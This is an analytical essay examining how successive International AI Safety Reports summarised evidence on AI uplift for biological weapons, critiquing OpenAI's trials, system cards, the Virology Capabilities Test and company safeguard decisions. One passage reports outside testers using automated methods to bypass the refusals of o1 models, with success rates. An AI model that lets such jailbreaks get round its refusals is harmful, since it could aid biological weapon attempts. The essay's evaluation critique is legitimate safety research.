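OpenAI summed up its finding as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. The second statement depends on the Bonferroni correction. A researcher who runs many tests will get some "significant" results by luck, so the correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people make 50 comparisons. At 5%, two or three of them would pass even if GPT-4 were useless. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, the threshold was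 0.1%.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, because it would not have needed the correction. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have presented the result in the footnote as its main finding. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated ideas in the hope that one will work. In his view, OpenAI needed only one test, because its obvious question was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He also noted that 25 people per group is a small sample, and that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

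This is a good argument about the main question, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the results. Choosing the measure afterwards brings back the problem the correction is meant to solve. Marcus himself wanted a larger trial with a single test fixed in advance.

His other numbers are weaker. On each of the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 were more likely to reach a score of 8, and Marcus compared this to tossing five coins and getting tails every time, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, as coin tosses are. If a few of the stronger experts happened to land in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably be ahead on every task. He also pointed out that on the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, against 1 of the 25 without. With five successes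 in all, a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would happen by luck about one time in six, and Marcus had picked this task after seeing the results.

OpenAI's own discussion is closer to Marcus's view than his article suggests. The company wrote that standard statistics are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas missing a real effect may do far more harm in a test for danger, such as this trial, which it had built as a "tripwire". Although the results were not statistically significant, it concluded that the research version of GPT-4 may improve experts' access to information about biological threats. Given this reasoning, its choice of a correction that makes missed effects more likely is odd. "At most" was also a poor choice of words, because a small trial can't establish an upper limit on an effect, and the true gain could as easily have been larger than the measured one as smaller.

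Much of the press coverage repeated the word "mild". Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* also relayed a suggestion from the technology site Gizmodo that OpenAI wanted to calm the policymakers who were putting pressure on it. The footnote is evidence against this, since a company trying to bury the result could have left the footnote out. Marcus guessed that the error was not deliberate.

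Even if the statistical questions were settled, it would be unclear how much a difference of 0.88 points matters. On OpenAI's scale, only a 10 represents success at a step, and the company chose 8 as its threshold for concern. It admitted that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It had also found step-by-step methods online more easily than it expected, and took this as a sign that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise.

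### The footnote in the interim report

The interim report addresses this dispute in one sentence and a footnote. The sentence describes the methods for measuring uplift as new and limited. The footnote adds that it is uncertain whether statistical significance is an effective measure of model risk, and that it is hard to decide how much extra access to information is dangerous.

OpenAI raises both doubts in its discussion of its own trial. The footnote cites no source, however, and does not mention the correction or that one of OpenAI's results would have been significant without it. A reader relying only on the interim report would not learn that the choice of test decided the outcome.

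The footnote helps to explain the word "mixed". RAND and OpenAI had both reported no significant difference, so judged by significance alone, the evidence was consistent. It is mixed only if OpenAI's gains count as evidence despite not being significant, and the footnote gives a reason to think they might.

The phrases "no clear evidence" and "no strong evidence" appear in the Key Information and the executive summary with no mention that experts disagreed about how to recognise such evidence. DSIT's web version prints the sentence about methods without a footnote marker, so its readers may miss the doubt.

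The phrase about helping malicious actors to "obtain biological pathogens" also describes the studies poorly. RAND's judges scored whole attack plans, and acquisition was one of five written tasks in OpenAI's trial. Nobody in either study obtained a pathogen.

### What changed after October 2023

The UK paper had called the matter unclear because nobody had compared chatbots with web search. By the time of the interim report, two teams had done so, but the report still called the matter unclear. The remaining doubts were about how to interpret a small difference, how large a difference would be dangerous, and whether any difference would carry over to a laboratory.

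In the interim report, "no clear current threat" replaced the earlier, unsourced judgement that the impact of AI was "still limited". The new wording had studies behind it. The biology section contains nothing like the UK paper's statement that AI would "almost certainly" lower barriers, and says only that experts "theorise" that AI and bioengineering together may have lowered them. The report also doesn't use "slightly easier", the phrase from the Bletchley roundtable, though that phrase fairly describes what OpenAI measured, at least for experts looking for information.

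The word "current" was the part of the finding most likely to become outdated. The interim report names GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the most advanced systems of its time. The RAND teams had used chatbots from summer 2023, and OpenAI had used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools, so neither study had tested any of the systems named. The next edition, which closed in December 2024, could cite OpenAI's test of the newer o1.

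## The January 2025 report: plans rated above those of experts

The interim report of May 2024 found no clear current threat. The January 2025 report opened its section on biological and chemical attacks with "growing evidence" that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development "for both novices and experts". It did not repeat or withdraw the earlier finding, so readers comparing the two editions have to work out what changed.

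The two reports differ partly in scope. The interim report reached no conclusion on chemical weapons and left it unclear whether biological AI tools counted as general-purpose AI. The January 2025 report's section covers both biological and chemical weapons. It also counts broadly capable biological tools, such as AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI, though it acknowledges that researchers disagree about which tools qualify.

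The rest comes almost entirely from the system card that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models in its o1 series. These models work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Every new figure about chatbots in the 2025 section comes from that card.

### What OpenAI compared

In the card, dated 12 September, OpenAI (2024) reported how well the models answered long written questions about creating a biological threat. It designed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that wrote the tasks for its GPT-4 trial. OpenAI showed 44 expert biologists pairs of answers to the same question, one from a model and one from a human expert. The biologists judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand, and which described a procedure easier to carry out in a laboratory. They made 5,575 comparisons across five versions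 of the models.

OpenAI set a high human standard by using only the three highest-scoring expert answers from an earlier test in which experts had used the internet. It reformatted them so that differences in style would influence the judges less. A model that beats these answers would presumably beat typical expert answers more often.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which covers the finished o1 model, repeated the comparison with 46 judges. It appeared on 5 December, the 2025 report's cutoff date for new evidence, and the report cites the September card instead. The table shows how often the judges preferred each model's answer to the expert's.

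| Model | More accurate | Easier to understand | Easier to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 (December card) | 75% | 69% | 80% |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was already about as accurate as the best experts, and o1-preview was clearly more accurate than they were.

OpenAI reported how often a model won but not by how much, so 72% could reflect large advantages or slight ones. The 2025 report calls the answers "plans", but the judges compared answers to individual questions, which doesn't test whether the stages of a plan fit together. They judged which answers were "easier to carry out" only by reading them. Because the human answers came from such a small pool of experts, thousands of comparisons can measure the judges' preferences precisely without showing how the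 models would do against other experts.

Most importantly, the comparison set a model working alone against experts with the internet, so it did not measure uplift.

The figures also describe versions of the models without safety training, which OpenAI keeps to test the worst case. The public versions refused questions about some stages so consistently that OpenAI gave no overall win rates for those versions. But when outside testers used automated methods to get around the refusals, the methods failed only 44% of the time against o1-preview and 15% of the time against o1-mini.

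In the closest thing to an uplift test in the card, only six biologists answered the long questions over a week with help from o1-preview. All six said it was significantly more useful than the internet alone and sped up their searches. Two said it had been significantly helpful in giving them information they would not have found online. The biologists also reported invented citations and trouble with the details of very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions. OpenAI had no comparison group, so these results are opinions about uplift from people who knew which tool they were using.

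### How the results reached the report

The 2025 report gives two headline percentages for "the o1 model", 72% for plans and 80% for laboratory instructions. The 72% is o1-preview's score for accuracy and the 80% is o1-mini's score for ease. No single model in the September card achieved both. The error turned out to be harmless because the finished o1 scored 75% and 80%, but a reader would have thought that one system had reached both scores by September.

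The Key Information also says that new models "surface information that experts struggle to find online", but the evidence for this is much weaker than the wording suggests. The body text refers to details that "expert evaluators could not find online" in the same sentence as the 72%, which gives the impression that the 44 judges had looked for the details and failed. The claim appears to come from the survey of six biologists, two of whom said something like it.

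The report also made a written test sound more practical than it was. Its chart shows that GPT-4o correctly answered 15% of questions about releasing a weapon, and o1 answered 80%. The body text presents the 80% as the success rate in "simulated mass production and delivery tasks", alongside 100% for production. OpenAI had asked for long written answers and had not simulated production or delivery. It used o1-preview to grade the answers, including o1-preview's own, and a model may be too generous to answers that resemble what it would have written. OpenAI checked the grading against the judgement of one trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted it. The report did warn that details of the tests were unavailable and that it was unclear how well they captured the practical difficulties.

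At least one of the report's mistakes made a model look worse. The report says that scores on a multiple-choice test of finding errors in laboratory protocols rose from 57% to 73%. The 73% belongs to a near-final version of o1-preview, and the final version scored 81%, according to the card.

The section's third main piece of evidence is OpenAI's decision to raise its rating of biological risk from "low" to "medium". The rating isn't independent evidence, because OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group based it on the company's own tests, including those behind the 72% and the 80%. Under OpenAI's rules, a model was rated "medium" if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat. In the card, OpenAI called this risk "limited" because such experts already know a great deal, though it thought the result might be an early sign of what was coming. The January 2025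 report gave the rating and its basis but left out the word "limited".

The International AI Safety Report also stretches the result to cover chemical weapons. It introduces the 72% figure by saying that language models can now provide detailed plans for "chemical and biological weapons", but OpenAI had restricted its September tests to biological threats, which it considered the catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry.

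### The claims about novices

The evidence about experts is at least relevant to the report's claims about them, but the references show why the section is harder to defend on novices.

| Claim in the 2025 report | Source cited | What the source did |
|---|---|---|
| Models help novices plan faster than the internet alone | Soice and colleagues | One-hour classroom exercise with no internet-only group |
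| Models can help users get round controls on materials | Soice and colleagues, and a chemistry study | The same exercise, and a demonstration of a model with chemistry tools |
| Earlier models gave no significant improvement over internet-only plans | RAND, OpenAI's GPT-4 trial and Meta's tests of Llama 3 | Comparisons with and without a model |
| o1 writes better plans than people with a PhD | OpenAI | Judges chose between two written answers |
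| Laboratory instructions from o1 beat those of experts | OpenAI | Judges gave an opinion on ease |

The first claim in the table is wrong as written, because Soice and colleagues had no internet-only group and so could not compare speeds. Two sentences later, the report cites three studies that found no significant improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, found no sign that the chatbot saved time.

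The Key Information omits the studies that found no significant improvement. It opens with the claim that barriers are falling for novices, then states that the models' practical usefulness to novices "remains uncertain". Both statements can be true, since a chatbot that explains a difficult paper lowers one barrier but the reader may still be stuck at the next. But the first statement is about what the evidence "shows", and for novices that evidence is one classroom exercise without a control group.

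The 2025 report handles one point better than its source, OpenAI's o1 system card. In the card, OpenAI stated without qualification that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because that takes hands-on laboratory skills the models cannot replace. The report omits this claim and notes instead that OpenAI had not tested the o1 models with non-experts.

The section doesn't cite better evidence on novices that was already available. Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, pointed to results in the GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI published in August 2024. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) On long biology questions, novices scored 20% to 30% with only the internet and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30% to 50%. Beginners with a chatbot therefore did at least as well as experts without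 one. Unlike the classroom exercise, these results compare people with and without a model, but they still come from a written test, and Righetti found the details scattered over several documents and hard to piece together.

### Experts and biological tools

The report also claims that AI could help experts design more dangerous or more targeted weapons. It bases this claim mainly on progress in biological AI tools. During 2024, the share of correct predictions of how proteins bind to small molecules rose from 42% to 90%. One tool designed proteins that bind to their targets up to 300 times more strongly than existing alternatives.

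Both results come from ordinary research, and a better drug-design tool is not automatically a better weapon-design tool. The report mostly keeps to this distinction. Its Key Information says experts "could potentially" use such tools for weapons or for defence. It adds that many of the tools are too complex for novices, and that connecting them to a chatbot still took technical knowledge.

The December card, which came too late for the report, contains evidence against the design claim as it applies to chatbots. OpenAI hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, to test whether o1 without its safeguards could help design new chemical or biological threats. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios "medium" and 12 "low". The model was good at summarising published work, but they found no significant uplift in designing feasible new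 threats.

### Secrecy, treaties and what nobody could rule out

After the opening claim, the Key Information section becomes much more cautious. It states that the real-world effect of AI on weapons development "remains unclear" because of secrecy, bans on testing, and a shortage of good evaluations.

Governments and companies keep much of the relevant evidence confidential, including what they know about potential attackers, the technical problems that hold attackers back, and some safety assessments of AI models. They want to avoid pointing anyone towards a promising method. Readers therefore cannot tell what the secret evidence shows. It might show that attackers are stuck at a stage where chatbots are no use, or that they have already used chatbots to get past it. The International AI Safety Report asks policymakers to combine the public findings with classified research, which suggests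 that some governments could reach a firmer view than the report does.

The testing bans come from the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The report expects these treaties to also constrain tests of tools that could design toxins. The bans don't explain the report's lack of laboratory trials with novices, because trials with harmless proxy tasks are legal. OpenAI was developing laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and released o1-preview before the evaluations were finished.

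The last hedge in the Key Information, that rapid progress on tests makes it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models", is the most easily misread. Once models score close to experts on a test, that test can no longer rule out the risk, and evaluators can't exclude it unless they have a harder one. That isn't evidence that the next model will be dangerous. Five months later OpenAI warned about its own future models, as Nolan (2025) reported for *Fortune* in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*.

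### The chair's note and the evidence dilemma

By the time the 2025 report came out, OpenAI had shared early results for o3, a more advanced model than o1, and Bengio added a chair's note about them at the front. o3 did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach.

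The note's chart covers tests of advanced mathematics, abstract reasoning, competition mathematics for students, and software engineering, but none of biology. Bengio connects o3 with biological weapons because earlier gains in science and programming had been followed by more evidence of risk in areas such as hacking and biology. He cautions that nobody outside OpenAI knew what o3 could do in practice, and that he had no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks. A mark beside the Key Information of the biological section refers readers to the note. The sections on reliability and bias have no such mark, so the writers evidently thought the biological findings more likely to become outdated. They were right, at least about knowledge tests, since o3 later outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols.

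Bengio also presented o3 as an example of what the report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers often have to act before there is much evidence. Safeguards imposed early may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all. Biology is a hard case because the strongest evidence of danger would be an attack. Waiting is also riskier with tools that anyone can download because, according to the report, there may be little anyone can do if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

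The report mentions two kinds of rules that companies and governments were using to try to ease the dilemma. Some require safeguards once there is new evidence of risk, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. OpenAI's rules in 2024 were mainly of the first kind. The company could release a model rated "medium" but had to reduce the risk of one rated "high" before release. A model was rated "high" if, for example, it gave enough help for someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a known threat. If OpenAI could not tell whether a model had crossed that line, the model stayed at "medium" and went on sale. Under the second kind of rule, the same uncertainty would have delayed the release.

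Of two critiques from late 2024, one argues that the evidence could not justify the level of concern about AI and biology, and the other argues that it could not justify OpenAI's assurances.

### Peppin and colleagues: too little evidence for strong claims

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published research and concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biorisk. They found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and weak or unclear in their methods. They judged that current language models and biological AI tools posed no immediate risk, but called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk in future.

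Peppin and colleagues base their case about language models on four studies. They criticise the exercise by Soice and colleagues for lacking an internet comparison, a flaw that also undermines the 2025 report's sentence on novices. RAND and OpenAI made the comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail to judge whether the result was significant. Peppin and colleagues list Gryphon Scientific as a partner in three of the four studies. The firm also helped write the o1 questions, so a large share of the evidence on both sides reflects one consultancy's view of what an attacker needs to know.

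They also object that information is only an early step toward an attack. Someone who knows what to do still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access. Researchers had not studied how better information affects the later steps. The 2025 report also states that expertise and resources remain "necessary barriers". But it treats a lower barrier to information as a finding in its own right, while Peppin and colleagues ask whether attacks become more likely, so both can be right.

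The disagreement over biological AI tools is more direct. The 2025 report describes fast progress on tests, but Peppin and colleagues argue that tools that do well on tests do less well in later use. Several studies had found that AlphaFold's predicted structures are less useful for drug design than structures measured in the laboratory. Peppin and colleagues also expected progress to be uneven, because biological data is expensive to produce and much of it is private.

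Peppin and colleagues' own review reads too much into studies that found no effect. They acknowledge that the samples were small, but still conclude that access to current chatbots "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack, which trials of that size cannot establish. They discuss the newest evidence, the o1 results, only briefly, in a passage on other ways AI might matter. There they repeat OpenAI's assurance about non-experts without asking how OpenAI had tested it. They add that the models gave experts no new knowledge, although two of OpenAI's six biologists had said otherwise.

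Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani signed this review and were also in the writing group for the 2025 report. Within two months, their names appeared on a paper that found the concerns unsupported and on a report that found "growing evidence" for them. That does not make them inconsistent, since the writing group had 28 members covering many subjects and the report doesn't identify who drafted the pages on biology. The contributors also state in the introductory pages that they still disagree on several questions, including major ones. The drafting rules asked the writers to explain where experts disagree, but the biology section never mentions that some of the report's own writers had just argued that the evidence was too weak.

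### Righetti: too little evidence for reassurance

Luca Righetti, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, examined the assurance that Peppin and colleagues had repeated. OpenAI had rated o1-preview "medium" rather than "high" because it judged that the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. Righetti asked what evidence OpenAI had for this and found three multiple-choice tests.

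Tests like these can support such a claim if they are clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails them. Righetti reviewed the three tests and found none that met both conditions.

The first test measures whether a model can explain how to fix a laboratory protocol that contains a deliberate error. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a failure would be informative. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, and human experts using Google had scored about 79% in the original study. OpenAI's card omits the human score, so its readers could not see that the model had matched the experts.

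The second test uses Gryphon Scientific's questions on tacit knowledge. OpenAI reported that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, scoring 69.1% against 66.7%. Again, there was no human score for comparison. Righetti pointed out that other difficult tests contain many faulty questions. In one popular set of virology questions, only 43% were free of errors. If Gryphon's test had similar problems, 69% might be as well as any expert could do.

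The third test, on planning how to copy and combine pieces of DNA, is the only one with a clear gap between experts and o1-preview. Experts scored about 60% and o1-preview scored 39.4%, while guessing would give 20%. But the test may be harder than what a novice would need. It was built to find out whether AI could assist professional biologists, and the experts had specialist software that o1-preview lacked. The US AI Safety Institute later gave models such software and saw no clear effect on this test. Righetti also found it suspicious that four of the five versions OpenAI tested scored exactly 39.4%. The card mentions only 33 questions, so that score means 13 correct answers, which makes the match less surprising.

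Righetti's more general objection is that OpenAI tested the models alone, whereas a novice using one can break a problem into parts, check an answer against the web and ask again. Novices using GPT-4o scored 50% to 70% on long biology questions, but GPT-4o alone seems to have scored close to zero on a later version of the test. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between. If it did not, a model's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it helps a person.

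Righetti argued that nobody, possibly not even OpenAI, could tell from these tests whether o1-preview deserved a "high" rating. Righetti also praised the company for publishing enough detail to allow this criticism, which other developers often did not do.

In the discussion below the post, the creator of BioLP-bench, another test on faulty protocols, raised a further doubt, noting that tests that should measure the same skill gave inconsistent results. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got similar scores on OpenAI's protocol test, 48% and 53%, but 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench. Someone replied that BioLP-bench might just be harder, since both experts and o1-preview scored about twice as high on OpenAI's test. The creator answered that the two groups of experts weren't comparable, because BioLP-bench had used graduate students for lack of money.

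OpenAI's December card filled some of the gaps that Righetti had identified. The company rewrote the protocol test so that models had to write their own answers, and recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to take it. Every model scored below both the scientists' median of 42% and the 57% scored by a consensus of their answers. On Gryphon's tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the median expert score of 57%, but none reached the expert consensus score of 80%. On BioLP-bench, the o1 models scored 33% to 36%, just under the "expert" average of 38.4%, which came from the graduate students.

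By Righetti's standard, the rewritten protocol test is evidence of a limit, since the models fell short of the experts. The other two results don't show a limit, because the models beat the typical expert on tacit knowledge. The December card nevertheless repeats, word for word, the September statement that the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats.

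## The October 2025 update: "limited and contested" evidence

By the autumn of 2025, newer models had overtaken those in the January report. In October, Bengio published the First Key Update, a short supplement on the areas that had changed most. He explained that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly report. Four paragraphs of the update deal with biological risk.

The October 2025 update states that, according to preliminary evaluations, AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", "though the evidence base remains ...". The January report had found "growing evidence" that barriers to weapons development were already falling, so the wording became more cautious while the models were improving. The update is also more open about disagreement. It cites the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues, which the January section on biology did not mention,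 as evidence of "significant debate" over whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers.

However, the Key Information just before these paragraphs states that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats while also strengthening defenses". Someone who read only this summary would conclude that AI was already increasing the danger, while the body text suggests that it might soon do so.

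### Which wording the evidence supports

Supporting the words "are uplifting" requires a study that compares people with and without an AI system. Among the documents that the update cites on biology, only Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports such a study for a 2025 model. In that trial, participants with the model wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than participants with only the internet. The update never mentions the trial. Even if it had, the trial is evidence of uplift in writing a plan, which falls well short of showing uplift in "biological threats".

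The claim fits cyberattacks better than biology. In the same chapter, Bengio cites company reports that criminal and state-linked groups were already using AI models to analyse software flaws and write code for hacking tools. The Key Information covers both fields in one sentence, as the Bletchley roundtable summary had done with "slightly easier", so it applies wording that suits hacking to biology as well. Hasty drafting may also have contributed, since the last sentence of the same bullet point repeats its verb.

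"Could soon assist" has the opposite fault, because the rest of the paragraph describes models that can already assist by answering troubleshooting questions. The drafters presumably meant enough help to make a weapon achievable, but they did not define "assist". By October 2025, models were helping people write better plans and answering specialist questions better than most specialists, but no laboratory trial had shown that this enabled a novice to do the work.

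"Limited" is a fair description of the sources. The update cites five documents on the kinds of help models could give. Three are from OpenAI, one is from Anthropic and one is from Google. Bengio notes that many studies in the field lack peer review or independent replication.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known figure in these paragraphs comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which was developed outside the AI companies. SecureBio, the organisation that followed up the MIT classroom exercise, built the test to measure how well AI models troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, many of which include an image. According to Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, SecureBio wanted questions that mattered in practice and that nobody could answer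 by searching the internet. Many of the questions rely on tacit knowledge.

SecureBio recommends a format in which each question comes with a list of statements, and the person or model gets credit only for selecting all the true statements and none of the false ones. If every question had five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get only about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44%.

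The real scores are close to these. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, and o3 scored 43.8%. So the experts' low average doesn't mean they knew little, and o3's lead may be smaller than a score about twice theirs suggests.

The 94% figure is the share of virologists o3 outscored, not the share of questions it answered correctly. SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on questions from that person's own speciality. The model got more than half of the questions wrong, so a beginner relying on it would often receive an answer with at least one error, and might not notice.

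The October update says that "current language models" do better than 94% of "tested subject experts", while the 2026 report says that o3 outperforms 94% of "domain experts". By dropping "tested", the 2026 report turns a finding about the people SecureBio recruited into a claim about virologists in general, but it correctly attributes the result to o3 rather than to language models as a group. Neither paraphrase mentions that the experts had the internet and were answering within their own specialities, which makes the result more impressive. They also omit o3's score of 43.8%, which makes it less impressive.

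Scores from different documents are hard to compare because testers use different versions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a more recent language model, lists 279 questions in the full test and leaves out the 172 that need images. OpenAI used 350 questions from SecureBio and reported an average human score of 40%, not 22.1%. It describes its version as multiple choice, and models score higher on simple multiple choice than on the strict format, as humans probably do too. On OpenAI's version, even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score.

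Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other common knowledge tests, because it targets practical know-how. They still treat a high score as ambiguous evidence of how much a model would help an amateur. The Beam report similarly describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Anthropic had set the experts' score of 22.1% as its threshold for concern. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company released without extra protections, had already passed it, so Anthropic called the test saturated when it assessed Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg think calling it saturated was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was still far from perfect. The test could still show which of two models knew more, but it could no longer show that a model knew less than an expert.

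### The safeguards of 2025

Three companies released models with extra protections between May and August 2025, and the update presents their decisions as a response to improved capabilities.

Anthropic was the first, applying AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4. This tier of its safety policy is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. It adds real-time filters on questions and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed these protections and might remove them later. It explained in the system card, which Ho and Berg quote, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

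Anthropic's tests had given mixed results. Claude Opus 4 passed the threshold on the VCT, but it beat the experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the threshold of 27. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. Anthropic cautioned that the human grading of the 33-question test was unreliable.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as "High" capability, the rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, while stating that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do so. OpenAI explained that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the rating and that small improvements could add up to reach it. In August, the company took the same position on gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons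 at length before answering. The October update applies that position to GPT-5 as a whole.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached an "alert threshold", an early warning that the company sets below the level it considers dangerous. A model reaches the dangerous level if it significantly helps an attacker with few resources, leading to a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. The main evidence was a review by 15 experts, eight of them from inside the company, who estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of an attack. But the model did not consistently help with all the hardest steps, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that real attempts are prone to failure and need restricted materials and specialised skills.

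| Model | The company's wording | The update's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" | Anthropic could not "rule out that further testing would uncover such capabilities" |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | No "definitive evidence", but a "precautionary approach" | OpenAI was "unable to rule out" that the models could assist novices |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the critical level | Technical knowledge "sufficient to be considered an early warning sign" |

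The update attributes the phrase "unable to rule out" to OpenAI, whose announcements of the two decisions do not contain it, but not to Google DeepMind, which did use it. The paraphrase of OpenAI is a reasonable inference, since a company that had ruled out the danger would not have needed the safeguards. But OpenAI's "no definitive evidence" emphasizes the lack of proof that the model is dangerous, while "unable to rule out" emphasizes the lack of proof that it is safe.

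### What "could not rule out" asserts

"Could not rule out" means that a developer's tests no longer provide enough reassurance that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can be confident that a weak model lacks the ability, and might one day be confident that a strong model has it. The phrase covers everything in between, so it fits a model with a 5% chance of having the ability as well as one with a 60% chance.

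The formula puts the burden on developers to show that a model is safe. Anthropic's policy requires the stronger protections if a model has reached the threshold or if the company has not yet shown that the model is sufficiently far below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4, saying that the company was not certain the model posed severe risks but had not ruled them out. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that releasing ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though OpenAI could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

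This reversed OpenAI's 2024 practice of leaving models at "medium" when their risk level was uncertain. The company now gave such models the higher rating and its accompanying safeguards.

This rule makes sense for deciding on safeguards, because an unnecessary filter that blocks some legitimate biology questions does much less harm than helping someone start an epidemic. But readers can mistake the decision to add safeguards for a finding that the model is dangerous. A developer whose tests have become too easy can't rule out much, whatever the real danger, and a developer that publishes no tests never has to say what it can't rule out. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published results of biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. If safeguard decisions count as signs of risk, the companies that test most will look the most dangerous.

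The companies' safeguards are the only item in the update's opening highlights that touches on biological weapons, so anyone who reads only that page learns what the companies decided but nothing about the evidence. The update repeats the decisions in the chapter on risks and at the end of the biological section. They are not independent of the other evidence there, because the update takes them from some of the same company documents that it cites for what the models can do. The January report used OpenAI's "medium" rating in the same way. Bengio does make clear that the safeguards were precautionary and that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence.

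The decisions to add safeguards are still some evidence of risk. Companies see results that they don't publish, and Ho and Berg point out that companies have an incentive to understate risks because safeguards slow them down. A company that adds safeguards anyway is probably somewhat worried. But Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to what Claude Opus 4 could do, which was that acting early let it practise the protections before it needed them.

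Some press coverage left out the uncertainty. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presents the increased risk as a fact, while the article's first sentence describes it as a possibility. NTI's *Risky Business*, by contrast, praised OpenAI for choosing the "High" rating without definitive evidence and recommended the same approach to other developers.

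Anthropic has since moved away from the formula. *Section 2*, an online summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's February 2026 policy as putting less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on judging overall risk. According to the summary, the model had probably crossed the threshold for help with known weapons.

### Brent and McKelvey against the doubters

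The update calls the evidence "contested" but hardly describes the dispute. In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey released the first version of their argument that existing AI models already increase the risk of biological weapons. The update cites them only for the point that users can get around many safeguards. It cites Peppin and colleagues for the debate itself, which directs readers to the doubters' source but not to the argument of their strongest opponents.

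Brent and McKelvey focus on tacit knowledge, which they define as knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. They break laboratory skill into separate abilities and argue that a language model can describe many of them, so the knowledge is no longer tacit. Their example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, learned from online sources, and solved unexpected problems as he went. They judge his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques scientists use with animal viruses.

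To test this, they asked three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a difficult virology procedure, and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance. They want better tests built around the steps that lead to success, but warn that it may be too late for such tests to make much difference.

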